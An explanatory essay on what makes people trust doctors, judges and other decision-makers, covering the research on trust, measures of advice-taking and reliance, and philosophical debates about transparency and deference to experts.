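# Whether trust in decision-makers depends on explanations or on social and emotional cues

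## What trusting a decision-maker means and how it is measured

Psychologists, philosophers, legal scholars and organisational researchers study trust in decision-makers. They ask why people accept the decisions of doctors, judges, managers and advisers whose reasoning they often cannot follow, and when people are right to do so. Trust may depend on explanations, which are statements of why someone made a decision or how they reached it. It may also depend on social cues, which are features of a speaker or setting, such as a face, tone of voice, air of confidence or rank, that affect trust apart from the content of what the speaker says. Computer scientists joined the debate when software began to advise on decisions that affect people's lives.

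A patient may agree to have her gallbladder removed on her surgeon's recommendation for different reasons. She may trust him, expecting that he can operate well and is inclined to act for her good, and so be willing to put herself in his hands. She may think him careless but go ahead because the pain is bad and no other surgeon has a free slot, in which case she relies on him without trusting him. She may obey him, following the direction because it comes from him, out of habit or for fear of losing her place on the list. Or she may look at the scan, weigh the chance of another attack against the risks of surgery, and find his reasons convincing, in which case she would accept the same argument from a stranger.

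All of these patients sign the same consent form, so the terms need to be distinguished. Reliance, the broadest term, means acting on someone's decision or advice, whatever one's attitude toward them. Obedience means doing what someone directs because of their authority or power. In practice, motives are mixed. Even a patient who agrees with every argument for gallstone surgery needs some trust in the surgeon, because those arguments don't show that the surgeon has steady hands.

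His role also changes during the day. He is an adviser until she signs, because she can reject his recommendation, and a decision-maker once she is under anaesthetic, because his choices then bind or affect her. A judge is a decision-maker throughout. Litigants have to pay the damages a judge orders even if they think the judge is incompetent, so compliance with a court is poor evidence of trust in it.

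### Willingness to be vulnerable

Much of the later research uses the definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995): "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, and it does not depend on being able to monitor or control that party.

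Vulnerability means having something to lose to another party, which rules out several things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any double-dealing. The threat removes the risk, so he doesn't need to trust the colleague. A boss who always turns on the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts her with bad news. A farmer who plants a crop risks losing it if the rain doesn't come, but this isn't trust because the rain is not another party.

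Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk on someone from actually taking it. A person can trust someone for years without risking anything. In their model, people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and take the risk only if their trust is greater. A patient can therefore trust her surgeon and still refuse a dangerous operation.

They name three grounds for trust. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the truster in particular, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. They illustrate these with an employee choosing a mentor. A well-connected and honest mentor may have no attachment to her, and if she confides a mistake, he may use the information to benefit the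 company at her expense. A kind mentor could damage her career despite good intentions if he does not know what to tell whom. They note in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list, in which listeners judge a speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill.

These grounds are the truster's perceptions of the decision-maker. Trustworthiness means actually being able and disposed to do what one is trusted to do, and people can overestimate or underestimate it.

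An explanation could affect any of the three grounds for trust. A surgeon who explains an operation well gives some evidence of skill, and the time he spends explaining may show that he cares. In the paper's hypothetical example about integrity, a middle manager makes a decision that does not fit her earlier ones, and her staff begin to doubt her principles. They stop doubting her when they learn that she was following orders from above. The paper is theoretical, presents no data, and covers only one person's trust in another inside an organisation. The paper warns that its propositions might not hold in other relationships, so anyone who applies the model to courts or hospitals, let alone software, is assuming that it also holds there.

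### Trust from judgement and trust from feeling

Trust often feels more like an attachment than an assessment. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) treats the two as separate forms of trust. Judgement-based trust, which McAllister calls cognition-based, rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and competence, while feeling-based (affect-based) trust rests on an emotional bond and mutual care. In the study, 194 managers and professionals rated their agreement with eleven statements about particular colleagues, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements measured judgement-based trust, including one that the colleague's track record gave no reason to doubt their competence. The other five measured feeling-based trust, including one that both people would feel a sense of loss if they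 could no longer work together.

Scores for judgement-based and feeling-based trust correlated at .63, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Judgement-based trust was more strongly correlated with ratings of the colleague's performance, most of them by a superior (.40, compared with .18 for feeling-based trust).

Later evidence casts doubt on this division. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) pooled 106 studies in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*. After correction for measurement error, the two forms correlated at .69 for trust in co-workers and .77 for trust in leaders. The two forms did not differ significantly in how closely they were related to job performance, job satisfaction or any other variable compared. The team also asked 31 academics with doctorates in organisational behaviour or psychology to class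 McAllister's statements as matters of thought, feeling or something else. Only 43% of their ratings of the five "feeling" statements classed them as feeling. Twenty-five academics put the statement about a sense of loss under feeling, but only three did so for the one about a colleague who will want to listen to one's difficulties at work.

Legood and colleagues conclude that trust is a single attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable, which can rest on many grounds, and that the "feeling" scale mostly measures a judgement about the relationship. Their evidence favours this reading, which makes it harder to set reasons against emotional cues. A surgeon's warm manner may lead a patient to believe that he cares about her, which is a belief about his benevolence and could be well founded. His manner may also simply improve her mood, which may raise her trust without changing her beliefs about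 him. Researchers cannot distinguish these routes with the usual questionnaires, so a finding that warmth raises trust does not by itself show that the trust is unreasonable.

### What an explanation might do for trust

The claim that explanations matter for trust can mean at least three things. It may mean that explanations cause trust. An experiment can test this by giving half of a surgeon's patients an explanation and the other half none, then comparing how much each group trusts the surgeon. It may mean that explanations justify trust, which depends on whether what the surgeon said gives the patient good reason to expect skilled and well-meant treatment. Or it may mean that explanations help people trust the right parties. To test that, a researcher needs to know which surgeons are good and which are bad, then check whether patients who hear explanations tell them apart better than patients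 who hear none.

A yes to one of these questions is compatible with a no to the others. A fluent, invented account may cause a great deal of trust and justify none of it. A sound account may justify trust in a patient who is too frightened to take it in, and cause none. Suppose, too, that every patient trusts her surgeon more after an explanation, and that bad surgeons explain themselves as smoothly as good ones. Trust then rises across the board and the patients are no better at choosing. The usual name for the goal here is calibrated trust, which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, take to be a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. (Philosophers disagree about whether someone who asks for reasons is still trusting at all.)

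### Questionnaires and games

Mayer and colleagues argued that trust has to be measured with a survey or something similar, because willingness is a state of mind, while risk-taking can be seen in behaviour. On a widely used survey scale that Mayer and Davis published in 1999, employees say whether they would give a particular person complete control over their future in the company, and whether they would give that person a critical task even if they could not monitor it.

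Respondents have nothing at stake when they give such answers, and the answers are sensitive to wording. When Legood and colleagues asked their 31 academics to classify the scale's statements about ability, almost all of them classed almost every statement as a matter of thought rather than feeling. But ten chose feeling for the statement that began "I feel very confident".

Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, contrast the psychological tradition with a behavioural one, which infers trust from people's cooperative choices in a game. The best-known example is the trust game. An experimenter gives one player a sum such as £10, and she can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the second player can return any part of the tripled amount. If she sends all £10, he receives £30. He can return £15, which leaves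 both of them better off than at the start, or keep it all, which leaves her with nothing. Researchers use the amount she sends as the measure of trust and the share he returns as the measure of trustworthiness.

Unlike a questionnaire, the trust game puts real money at stake. But a player may send money out of generosity or a taste for gambling, and Mayer and colleagues point out more generally that behaviour in games can look trusting but have other motives. The game also mainly measures trust in the other player's benevolence and integrity. Sending back £15 takes no skill, so the game is a poor measure of trust in a surgeon whose competence is in question.

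### Weight of advice

Research on advice mostly uses an arrangement called the judge-adviser system, in which "judge" just means the person with the last word. The judge makes a first estimate, sees the adviser's, and gives a final one. The measure of influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins. Her adviser says 140, and she settles on 112. She moved 12 of the 40 coins between the two guesses, so the weight she gave the advice is 12/40 = 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice, 0.5 if she had split the difference, and 1 if she had adopted the adviser's guess.

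The first estimate is necessary because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final answer may be close to the advice for different reasons. A second guesser who started at 139 and stayed there ends one coin away from the adviser, much nearer than the woman who ended at 112, but his weight is 0 because the advice has not moved him.

The ratio has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can become absurd when the two are close. For example, a judge who starts at 100, hears 101 and finishes at 103 gets a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sensibly leaves out rounds in which the gap is under five units, and sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The drawback is that a judge who moves away from the advice, and whose true weight is negative, is counted as having ignored it.

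Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate the two parties are. If neither errs systematically in one direction and their errors are independent, the judge's average squared error is smallest when

best weight = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ is the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and V₂ that of the adviser's. For two equally good guessers this gives 0.5. If the judge's errors typically run to 20 coins and the adviser's to 10, it gives 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. Over many such guesses that weight would leave an average squared error of 80, against 205 for a weight of 0.3 and 400 for ignoring the advice, so the woman with the jar has moved too little. People do seem to err on this side. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) sums up earlier findings that judges use good advice more than bad, but overweight their own opinions and discount advice that lies far from them.

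When a decision is yes or no, people can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count decisions instead. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice, and the switch rate is the share in which people change their minds after the adviser disagrees. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first decision, because none of the ten students in a trial had changed a decision that the advice confirmed. The switch rate is more informative because a high agreement rate, as Spillner and colleagues note, may only mean that the user and adviser think alike. In their study of AI advice, both rates correlated with stated trust at only .25, so neither can replace a questionnaire.

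### Appropriate reliance

None of these measures shows whether the trust was deserved, so researchers also look at appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

A gain in one respect can easily hide a loss in another, as an invented example shows. A user works through 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, once without explanations and once with them.

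| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |

In this example, she always makes an error when she rejects right advice and always decides correctly when she rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she follows right advice in 60 cases and rejects wrong advice in 12, for a total of 72 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows right advice in 72 cases and rejects wrong advice in 6, for a total of 78. An experimenter who counted only correct decisions would report that explanations help.

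Yet she has become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, she follows 75% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 35 percentage points. With explanations, she follows 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, a difference of 20 points. Her score improved because she followed more advice, both right and wrong (86 recommendations instead of 68), and the adviser is usually right. She would have scored 80 if she had followed all 100 recommendations without reading them.

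The gain also depends on how often the adviser is right. If her habits stayed the same and only half of the recommendations were right, she would decide correctly in 67.5% of cases without explanations and in 60% with them. She would do equally well either way if the adviser were right two times in three. Some errors are also worse than others. In the original example, she rejects 12 fewer right recommendations with explanations but accepts 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the recommendation is for surgery, she is better off without explanations.

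## Philosophical accounts of trust and what each says about asking for reasons

A user can follow good advice and reject bad advice without trusting her adviser, for instance by working out every answer herself. Philosophers give different accounts of what else trust requires. On most of these accounts, she can ask for reasons and still trust him, but on one it is harder to see how she could.

### What trust adds to reliance

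The political theorist Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that one person trusts another when she believes it is in his interest to take her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, since her interests have become part of his. The book opens with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant after each audit, and the merchant always returns it with a gift. When the colonel is about to lose his command and asks for the last loan back, the merchant denies ever receiving any money. No more loans were coming, so the merchant no longer had a reason to look after the colonel's interests.

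If Hardin is right, a surgeon's medical reasons matter to trust mainly as evidence of his motives and skill. A patient may learn more by asking whether the hospital pays the surgeon for each operation. On Hardin's account, such questions don't threaten trust, because trust is a belief and beliefs should rest on evidence.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by goodwill. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers with nowhere else to go may still rely on the shop because they expect new security guards to deter poisoners. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

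She adds that people trust someone *with* something and leave him some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped the limits of that discretion, even if he meant well. But people have to let surgeons and plumbers decide exactly what will put things right, so a careless surgeon can pass off the result as an honest misjudgement. Trusting him therefore includes trusting him not to mislead his patients about how he used his discretion. On this account, a patient can trust a surgeon without being given a reason for every cut, but any explanation he does give has to be true.

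According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, most later philosophers dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Onora O'Neill offered one counterexample, observing that a patient may trust a doctor simply for his professionalism, without expecting goodwill from him.

In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Richard Holton argues that to trust someone is to rely on him and to be ready to feel betrayed if he lets you down. That readiness is part of the participant stance, the attitude people take toward those they praise, blame and hold responsible. Holton thinks people can decide to trust without first believing that the trust will be honored. In a popular drama exercise, for example, people let themselves fall into one another's arms, and they can decide to trust the others before believing that anyone will catch them. Likewise, a shopkeeper who knows that a new assistant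 has been convicted of petty theft can decide to trust him with the till.

Trust of this kind can come before any explanation. But it is natural to ask for an explanation once someone fails, because holding people responsible includes asking them to account for what they did. A patient who demands to know why her surgeon left a swab inside her is treating him as someone she trusted, since people don't demand explanations from objects they rely on, such as a shelf that collapses.

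Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), treats trust mainly as a feeling. She describes it as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in some area, together with the expectation that knowing someone is counting on them will move that person to act. This optimism affects how people interpret evidence. If a surgeon fails to ring when he promised, a patient who trusts him assumes an emergency has kept him in theatre, while one who distrusts him suspects he is hiding bad news. His explanation the next day may reassure the first patient but sound like an excuse to the second. Giving reasons may therefore do little to create trust where optimism is missing. Baier, in *Trust*, a later lecture, held that if trust is any of belief, feeling or will, it is all three.

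Katherine Hawley argues in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. Suppose a woman often brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague gets into the habit of eating the leftovers. If she brings less one day, he goes hungry, but she has not betrayed him, because she never made a commitment to feed him.

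On Hawley's account, whether refusing to explain a decision breaks trust depends on whether the decision-maker has committed to explaining it. A surgeon may have committed to telling patients why he recommends an operation, by promising to or by joining a profession that requires it. A patient who asks for his reasons is then asking for something she trusts him to provide, and he would break that trust by refusing. A plumber who has committed only to stopping a leak breaks no commitment by keeping his reasons to himself.

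Nguyen describes a kind of trust that requires no view of anyone's motives. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will. The attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will do its job with a further disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. After another driver swerved across a country highway and hit him head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them on average, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. He presents unquestioning trust as one form among others, which can exist alongside trust based on goodwill or commitment.

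Small children seem to trust in this way. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him and has no reasons for doing so. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) likewise describes a basic trust that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. If that is right, trust cannot begin with explanations, because children have to trust people before they can understand an explanation.

### Testing the accounts on hard cases

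According to a well-known story, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walks. Baier says that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down. Most of the accounts agree with her, though for different reasons. Kant had no stake in his neighbours' punctuality, did not walk out of goodwill toward them, and had promised them nothing. Only Nguyen's account leaves room for trust here, if the neighbours adjusted their clocks without question. He argues that a hiker on dangerous ground can trust a stranger by stepping wherever she steps, even if she does not know he is behind her. The neighbours did not need to know why Kant walked when he did, because his record of punctuality was enough.

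Holton used another case against Baier. A confidence trickster who begs an old man for the fare home relies on the man's goodwill, yet it would be odd to say that the trickster trusts him. Holton's account does not count this as trust, because the trickster would not feel betrayed by a refusal. Hawley's does not either, because the old man has made no commitment. Jones's account has more trouble excluding the case, since the trickster may well expect the old man to be moved by the thought that the trickster is counting on him. On most of these accounts the old man does trust the trickster, whose ready explanation helped win him over, but a definition of trust is not enough to determine whether he is right to do so.

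Climbers say that they trust their ropes. Most of the accounts have to treat this as loose talk about reliance, since a rope has no interests, goodwill or commitments. Tallant's *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* argues that people really do trust inanimate objects. Nguyen agrees, and points out that a climber can rely on a rope without trusting it. A novice halfway up a wall is relying on her rope with her life, but she may be unable to stop worrying even if she knows that modern ropes do not break in normal use. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has novices jump off the wall over and over until they are bored. By then they trust the rope, though they have learned no new argument for its safety.

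Nguyen thinks people can feel betrayed by a climbing rope, much as they feel betrayed by a failing memory, because they have made the rope part of how they act. But a climber does not hold a rope responsible, and Nguyen grants that objects are not open to moral criticism. His account therefore explains the ease that trust brings better than the grievance people feel when someone breaks their trust.

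### Whether asking for reasons excludes trust

A patient who demands every reason before she consents presents a harder case. A short argument concludes that she does not trust her surgeon:

1. To trust someone is to stop checking on them.
2. To demand reasons is to check.
3. So to demand reasons is a way of not trusting.

The argument has some force, since a manager who reads all of an employee's emails can hardly claim to trust him, even if she never finds anything wrong. Nguyen similarly says that active investigation is a sign that trust is missing, whatever the answers are.

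Only Nguyen's account defines trust partly as an end to questioning. On Hardin's account, checking is a way to gather evidence for the belief that someone is trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues require a willingness to be vulnerable, but a person can have that willingness and still check.

Even Nguyen allows a good deal of questioning. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may doubt one claim about the cast of an old film and still believe the rest without question. A scientist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she acts on her recollection of when her doctor's appointment is. People can also question a source thoroughly before they come to trust it, so a patient may ask for reasons to decide whether to trust her surgeon, and stop worrying once she trusts the surgeon. Her questions need not express suspicion. Nguyen reports that Hawley insists on a neutral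 state between trust and distrust, and a patient who has just met her surgeon is probably in that state.

A request for reasons is sometimes a request for useful information rather than a check on the decision-maker. A patient who is sure that everything her surgeon says will be true may still want to hear what her gallbladder does, so that she knows what to eat after it is removed, or what the likely benefits are, so that she can weigh them against a scar and time off work.

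When she does ask in order to check, she still has to trust him to be honest, because his answer is useful only if he is. Suppose she asks why he prefers surgery to waiting, and he says that her stones will probably cause another attack. She no longer takes his recommendation on trust, but she has to take his forecast on trust unless she can test it.

The argument does apply to a patient who wants every reason and will withdraw if one is missing. She cannot get them all. A skilled surgeon has an intuitive feel for which angles of cut are dangerous, as Nguyen points out in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), and he may be unable to put it into words. The patient also leaves him no discretion, so in Baier's sense she has entrusted him with very little. *Baier's Hume*, a discussion of Baier's work, reports that Baier counted two opposite habits among the pathologies of trust: constantly testing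 the trusted person, and requiring no checks at all for fear of giving offence. A patient too embarrassed to ask her surgeon anything has the second habit.

### Trust that would survive disclosure

In Baier's view, a relationship of trust is morally sound if it would survive each party's learning what the other relies on to keep it going. This test does not depend on how many questions people ask.

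Her example is a husband who entrusts his wife with the care of their children. He may be counting on her fear of what he would do if she crossed him. If she finds this out, she has a motive to use her discretion to escape his power, and he can no longer count on her as he did. She may be counting on her skill at hiding breaches of trust or charming him into forgiving them. If he finds this out, he will be harder to fool. Love, concern for a shared good and pride in doing a job well usually survive the discovery that someone is counting on them. People don't normally care less about their children because someone is counting on them to care, and they may even care more.

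The test gives disclosure a role even when trust is emotional, because it concerns the grounds of the trust rather than the reasons for each decision. Suppose a patient trusts her surgeon for his warmth and could not follow a medical explanation. If he is warm because he cares about her, they could both know that she relies on his warmth without weakening her trust. But if he puts on a warm manner because charmed patients don't ask how many of his operations go wrong, he is relying on her ignorance, and her trust would probably collapse if she knew why he was warm. A surgeon could also explain an operation in full and still fail the test, if he counted on the explanation to keep the patient from asking about his record.

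A relationship can pass Baier's test even when the trust is mistaken. A surgeon and his patient may both know that she relies on his professional pride, but he may be proud and still be bad at his job. Baier says it is only one test among others, and she allows for exceptions. The police rely partly on people's fear of punishment, and citizens can accept that intelligence officers keep secrets from them. The test also depends on people resenting exploitation, so a terrible relationship may pass if the victim does not mind.

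Baier also worries that the test deals with one relationship at a time and offers little guidance on brief encounters or the wider network of trust. Applying it can also do harm, since trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots". A couple who interrogate each other about why they stay together may damage a marriage that had nothing wrong with it. She suggests keeping the test for cases where some distrust already exists, but admits that this is a risky bet that the system people live in is just. People whom the system has taught not to complain may never get as far as applying the test.

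### Well-placed trust and the costs of transparency

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that more trust cannot be the goal if some trust deserves to collapse. The clients of a crooked financial adviser, for example, would be better off trusting him less. The goal should be well-placed trust, which goes to people who deserve it. O'Neill thinks that people place trust well by active enquiry, which means asking questions, listening to the answers and seeing how well claims hold up over time. For her, asking for reasons is part of trusting sensibly.

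She is much more critical of transparency, which in this debate means making information about decisions available to outsiders. In a passage Nguyen quotes, she warns that people who know all their words will become public may massage the truth. Head teachers and employers, for example, may write references too bland to be useful. The public then has less reason to believe the extra information it receives. A patient in a consulting room is better placed because she can follow a vague answer with another question.

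O'Neill's worry is that experts will do what they would have done anyway and invent reasons for the record. Nguyen argues that having to explain themselves to outsiders can also change what they do. His argument runs as follows:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the reasons on which experts in fact act.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can grasp.
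4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts say and do.

The argument depends most on the claim that experts' reasons are often inaccessible to non-experts. Nguyen gives two grounds for this. Some reasons are fully explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's objection to how someone analysed data. Others rest on skilled perception. For example, an experienced paediatrician can see at a glance, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact, that a baby needs urgent attention.

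The distortion can be mild or severe. For example, an official who awards grants to theatres may have to show the public that the money was well spent. If nobody can check, he may choose plays on artistic merit and make up a reason the public will like afterwards, which is the deception O'Neill feared. If the public can look up ticket sales, he may consider only plays that will sell reasonably well, and choose among those on merit. In the worst case, he picks whichever plays will sell best and makes no use of his knowledge of theatre. The National Endowment for the Arts, the American arts funding agency, came under similar pressure when its overseers in Congress cited poor box-office returns as evidence that it had mishandled funds.

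Nguyen takes another case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty can drive out trafficking without any police action, but it also lowers the number of convictions, so countries that succeeded this way looked like failures.

These cases are good evidence that public measures can distort expert work, but weaker evidence about explanations, because the harm comes mostly from crude scores such as ticket sales and conviction counts. A surgeon who tells a patient why he recommends an operation faces different pressure from one whose hospital publishes his patients' death rate. Nguyen also says he chose the starkest examples he could find, so they cannot show how often transparency does more harm than good.

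### The case for making experts explain themselves

Defenders of transparency worry more about what experts do when nobody is checking their work. Jeremy Bentham, whom Nguyen quotes, thought that power corrupts officials and that in making laws "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". According to *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance*, the prevailing view is that transparency improves decisions and oversight and can restore trust that secrecy has damaged, though the volume's contributors challenge this view.

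A defender of transparency can also argue from Nguyen's own premise. If outsiders cannot grasp an expert's reasons, they cannot tell a subtle judgement from a favour to a friend. An official who gives a grant to his old classmate can claim to see something in the play that the public cannot, just as an honest official would. Catching the dishonest official may justify some loss of good judgement. Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks transparency is often reasonable and sometimes necessary, especially when the stakes are high or there is good reason to suspect corruption, and that people have to accept a painful compromise.

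One compromise is to have experts explain themselves to other experts. A second surgeon can assess reasons that a patient wouldn't understand. But patients then have to trust the second surgeon, who may be inclined to protect a colleague, so they face the same choice between trust and transparency again.

The case for transparency is also stronger when experts lack some of the knowledge a decision requires. Nguyen's example is COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its designers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, such as when deciding whether to use data on social and economic status, but their training had not made them experts on fairness.

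He makes a similar exception for medicine. Doctors know what an operation is likely to do, but each patient is the authority on what she wants from her health. Having to justify an operation in terms of her aims does not make a surgeon distort his expert judgment for the sake of people who lack it, because his expertise never covered those aims. For example, a singer may refuse a routine throat operation because of a small risk to her voice, and her surgeon cannot know whether the risk is worth taking until he has explained it to her and heard her answer.

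## Deferring to experts whose reasons one cannot follow

The singer knows how much her voice matters to her, but she has to take the surgeon's word for how large the risk is. Even if he showed her the studies behind his estimate, she could not tell whether they were any good. If she believes him anyway, she is deferring to him, which means accepting a claim because of who made it, without judging the reasons herself. Philosophers disagree about when deference is reasonable and about what an explanation can do for a listener who cannot assess it.

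### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence. His layperson has not done the research. She lacks the training to do it, and perhaps the talent to be trained. She can't assess the evidence if someone shows it to her, and she may not even understand it. (Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, says that he believes relativity physics on these terms.) His argument runs as follows:

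1. The layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has carried out the inquiry that would produce evidence for a claim.
2. So she has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for the claim.
3. Anyone who has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim has good reasons to believe it.
4. So she has good reasons to believe the claim, even if she could not understand the evidence.

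Hardwig defends the third step mainly by arguing that denying it would make most of a person's beliefs irrational. People in a complex culture collectively know far more than anyone could learn alone, so if only a person's own evidence counted, her beliefs would become less rational as the culture learned more. Scientists would be no better off. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, five groups in different places analysed it, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

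He also gives a more direct reason for the third step. When a question needs long inquiry, people who have done it are less likely to be wrong than people who haven't. A layperson who insists on thinking for herself about everything will therefore end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. If she raises an objection, only the experts can tell whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it is bad even though it still seems good to her.

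Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if she thinks the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. A patient who cannot assess a surgeon's arguments has to rely partly on evidence about his motives.

A layperson who learns that physicists have evidence for relativity has more reason than before to think it is correct, so her deference to them is not blind faith. Hardwig seems to invite the charge of blind faith by denying that her reasons are evidence for relativity itself. He says the case for relativity is no stronger after she learns of the physicists' evidence, which is true of the total case but not of her own. He adds that most of his argument holds even if such reasons do count as evidence.

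The objection is stronger against the first step, because it is unclear how she knows that the surgeon has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig thinks that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that to check on one expert she has to ask another, whom she must then trust. If every check requires trusting another expert, it is hard to see where her good reasons come from.

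### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, says that such blind trust would leave the layperson without rational justification. He tries to show that she can have better grounds for trust, using the hard case in which two experts contradict each other and she has no opinion of her own. When even the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief or accepting that the choice will not be rational. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

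The arguments are the closest thing to an explanation. Many of their statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. She may also be unable to tell how well they support the conclusion. She can therefore rarely gain *direct* justification, which requires her to have good reason to accept the premises and to see that the conclusion follows from them.

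A layperson who can't follow the experts' reasons may still gain *indirect* justification for believing one expert over another, by judging who argues better. Suppose two surgeons debate an operation in front of a patient. The first answers every point the second makes, while the second leaves several points unanswered. The patient can't tell whether the answers are correct, but she can infer from the way the surgeons argue that the first probably knows more, and so is more likely to be right.

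In this second kind of reasoning, an explanation works much as a cue does. A colleague who hears the surgeon's argument can believe the conclusion because of the argument's content, while the patient believes it because giving such an argument is a sign of expertise, like a framed diploma. She must follow enough of the exchange to notice who left a point unanswered, so she is responding to more than tone of voice. But she would be as impressed by a false answer as by a true one if nobody exposed it. The sign should therefore be more reliable in a debate, where a competent opponent can attack a bad answer, than in a consultation with one surgeon.

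Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may show that an expert has already thought about the objections, though he calls such signs tenuous. Skilled debaters and coached witnesses also reply smoothly. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can profit from it, as in courts where each side hires its own experts.

Agreement by other experts seems more solid, but its value depends on how they came to agree. On hearing that an expert believes a claim, a novice should revise her odds that it is true by this rule:

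new odds = old odds × (chance he would believe it if true / chance he would believe it if false).

Suppose a layperson gives a claim even odds of being true, and an expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert is four times as likely to believe the claim if it is true, so learning that he believes it raises the layperson's odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second expert who is equally reliable and reached the same view independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But a disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 80% no matter how many such disciples agree.

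A second person's agreement supports the first expert's opinions only if that person exercises some independent judgment. Someone who adopts only 40% of those opinions still adds no support if he is as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. Goldman therefore denies that a novice should simply accept whatever most experts believe. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not think their numbers gave her reason to side with them. She needs grounds to think that the experts would have caught some of one another's mistakes, and she often has such grounds with working scientists, who have reason to criticise one another.

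Credentials have a similar weakness. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the examiners consider fundamental, so a degree is partly evidence that its holder agrees with the people who awarded it.

Evidence about experts' interests is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that funding distorted the results, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. But a novice who knows nothing else about two conflicting studies has a reason to prefer the one without company funding. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder for her to detect, and it makes agreement within the profession less informative.

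Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. She can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a question that is beyond her at one time can be easy at another. In 2001, only astronomers could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, someone who could not diagnose a broken air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. An expert who is repeatedly right about questions with many possible answers is probably not just lucky.

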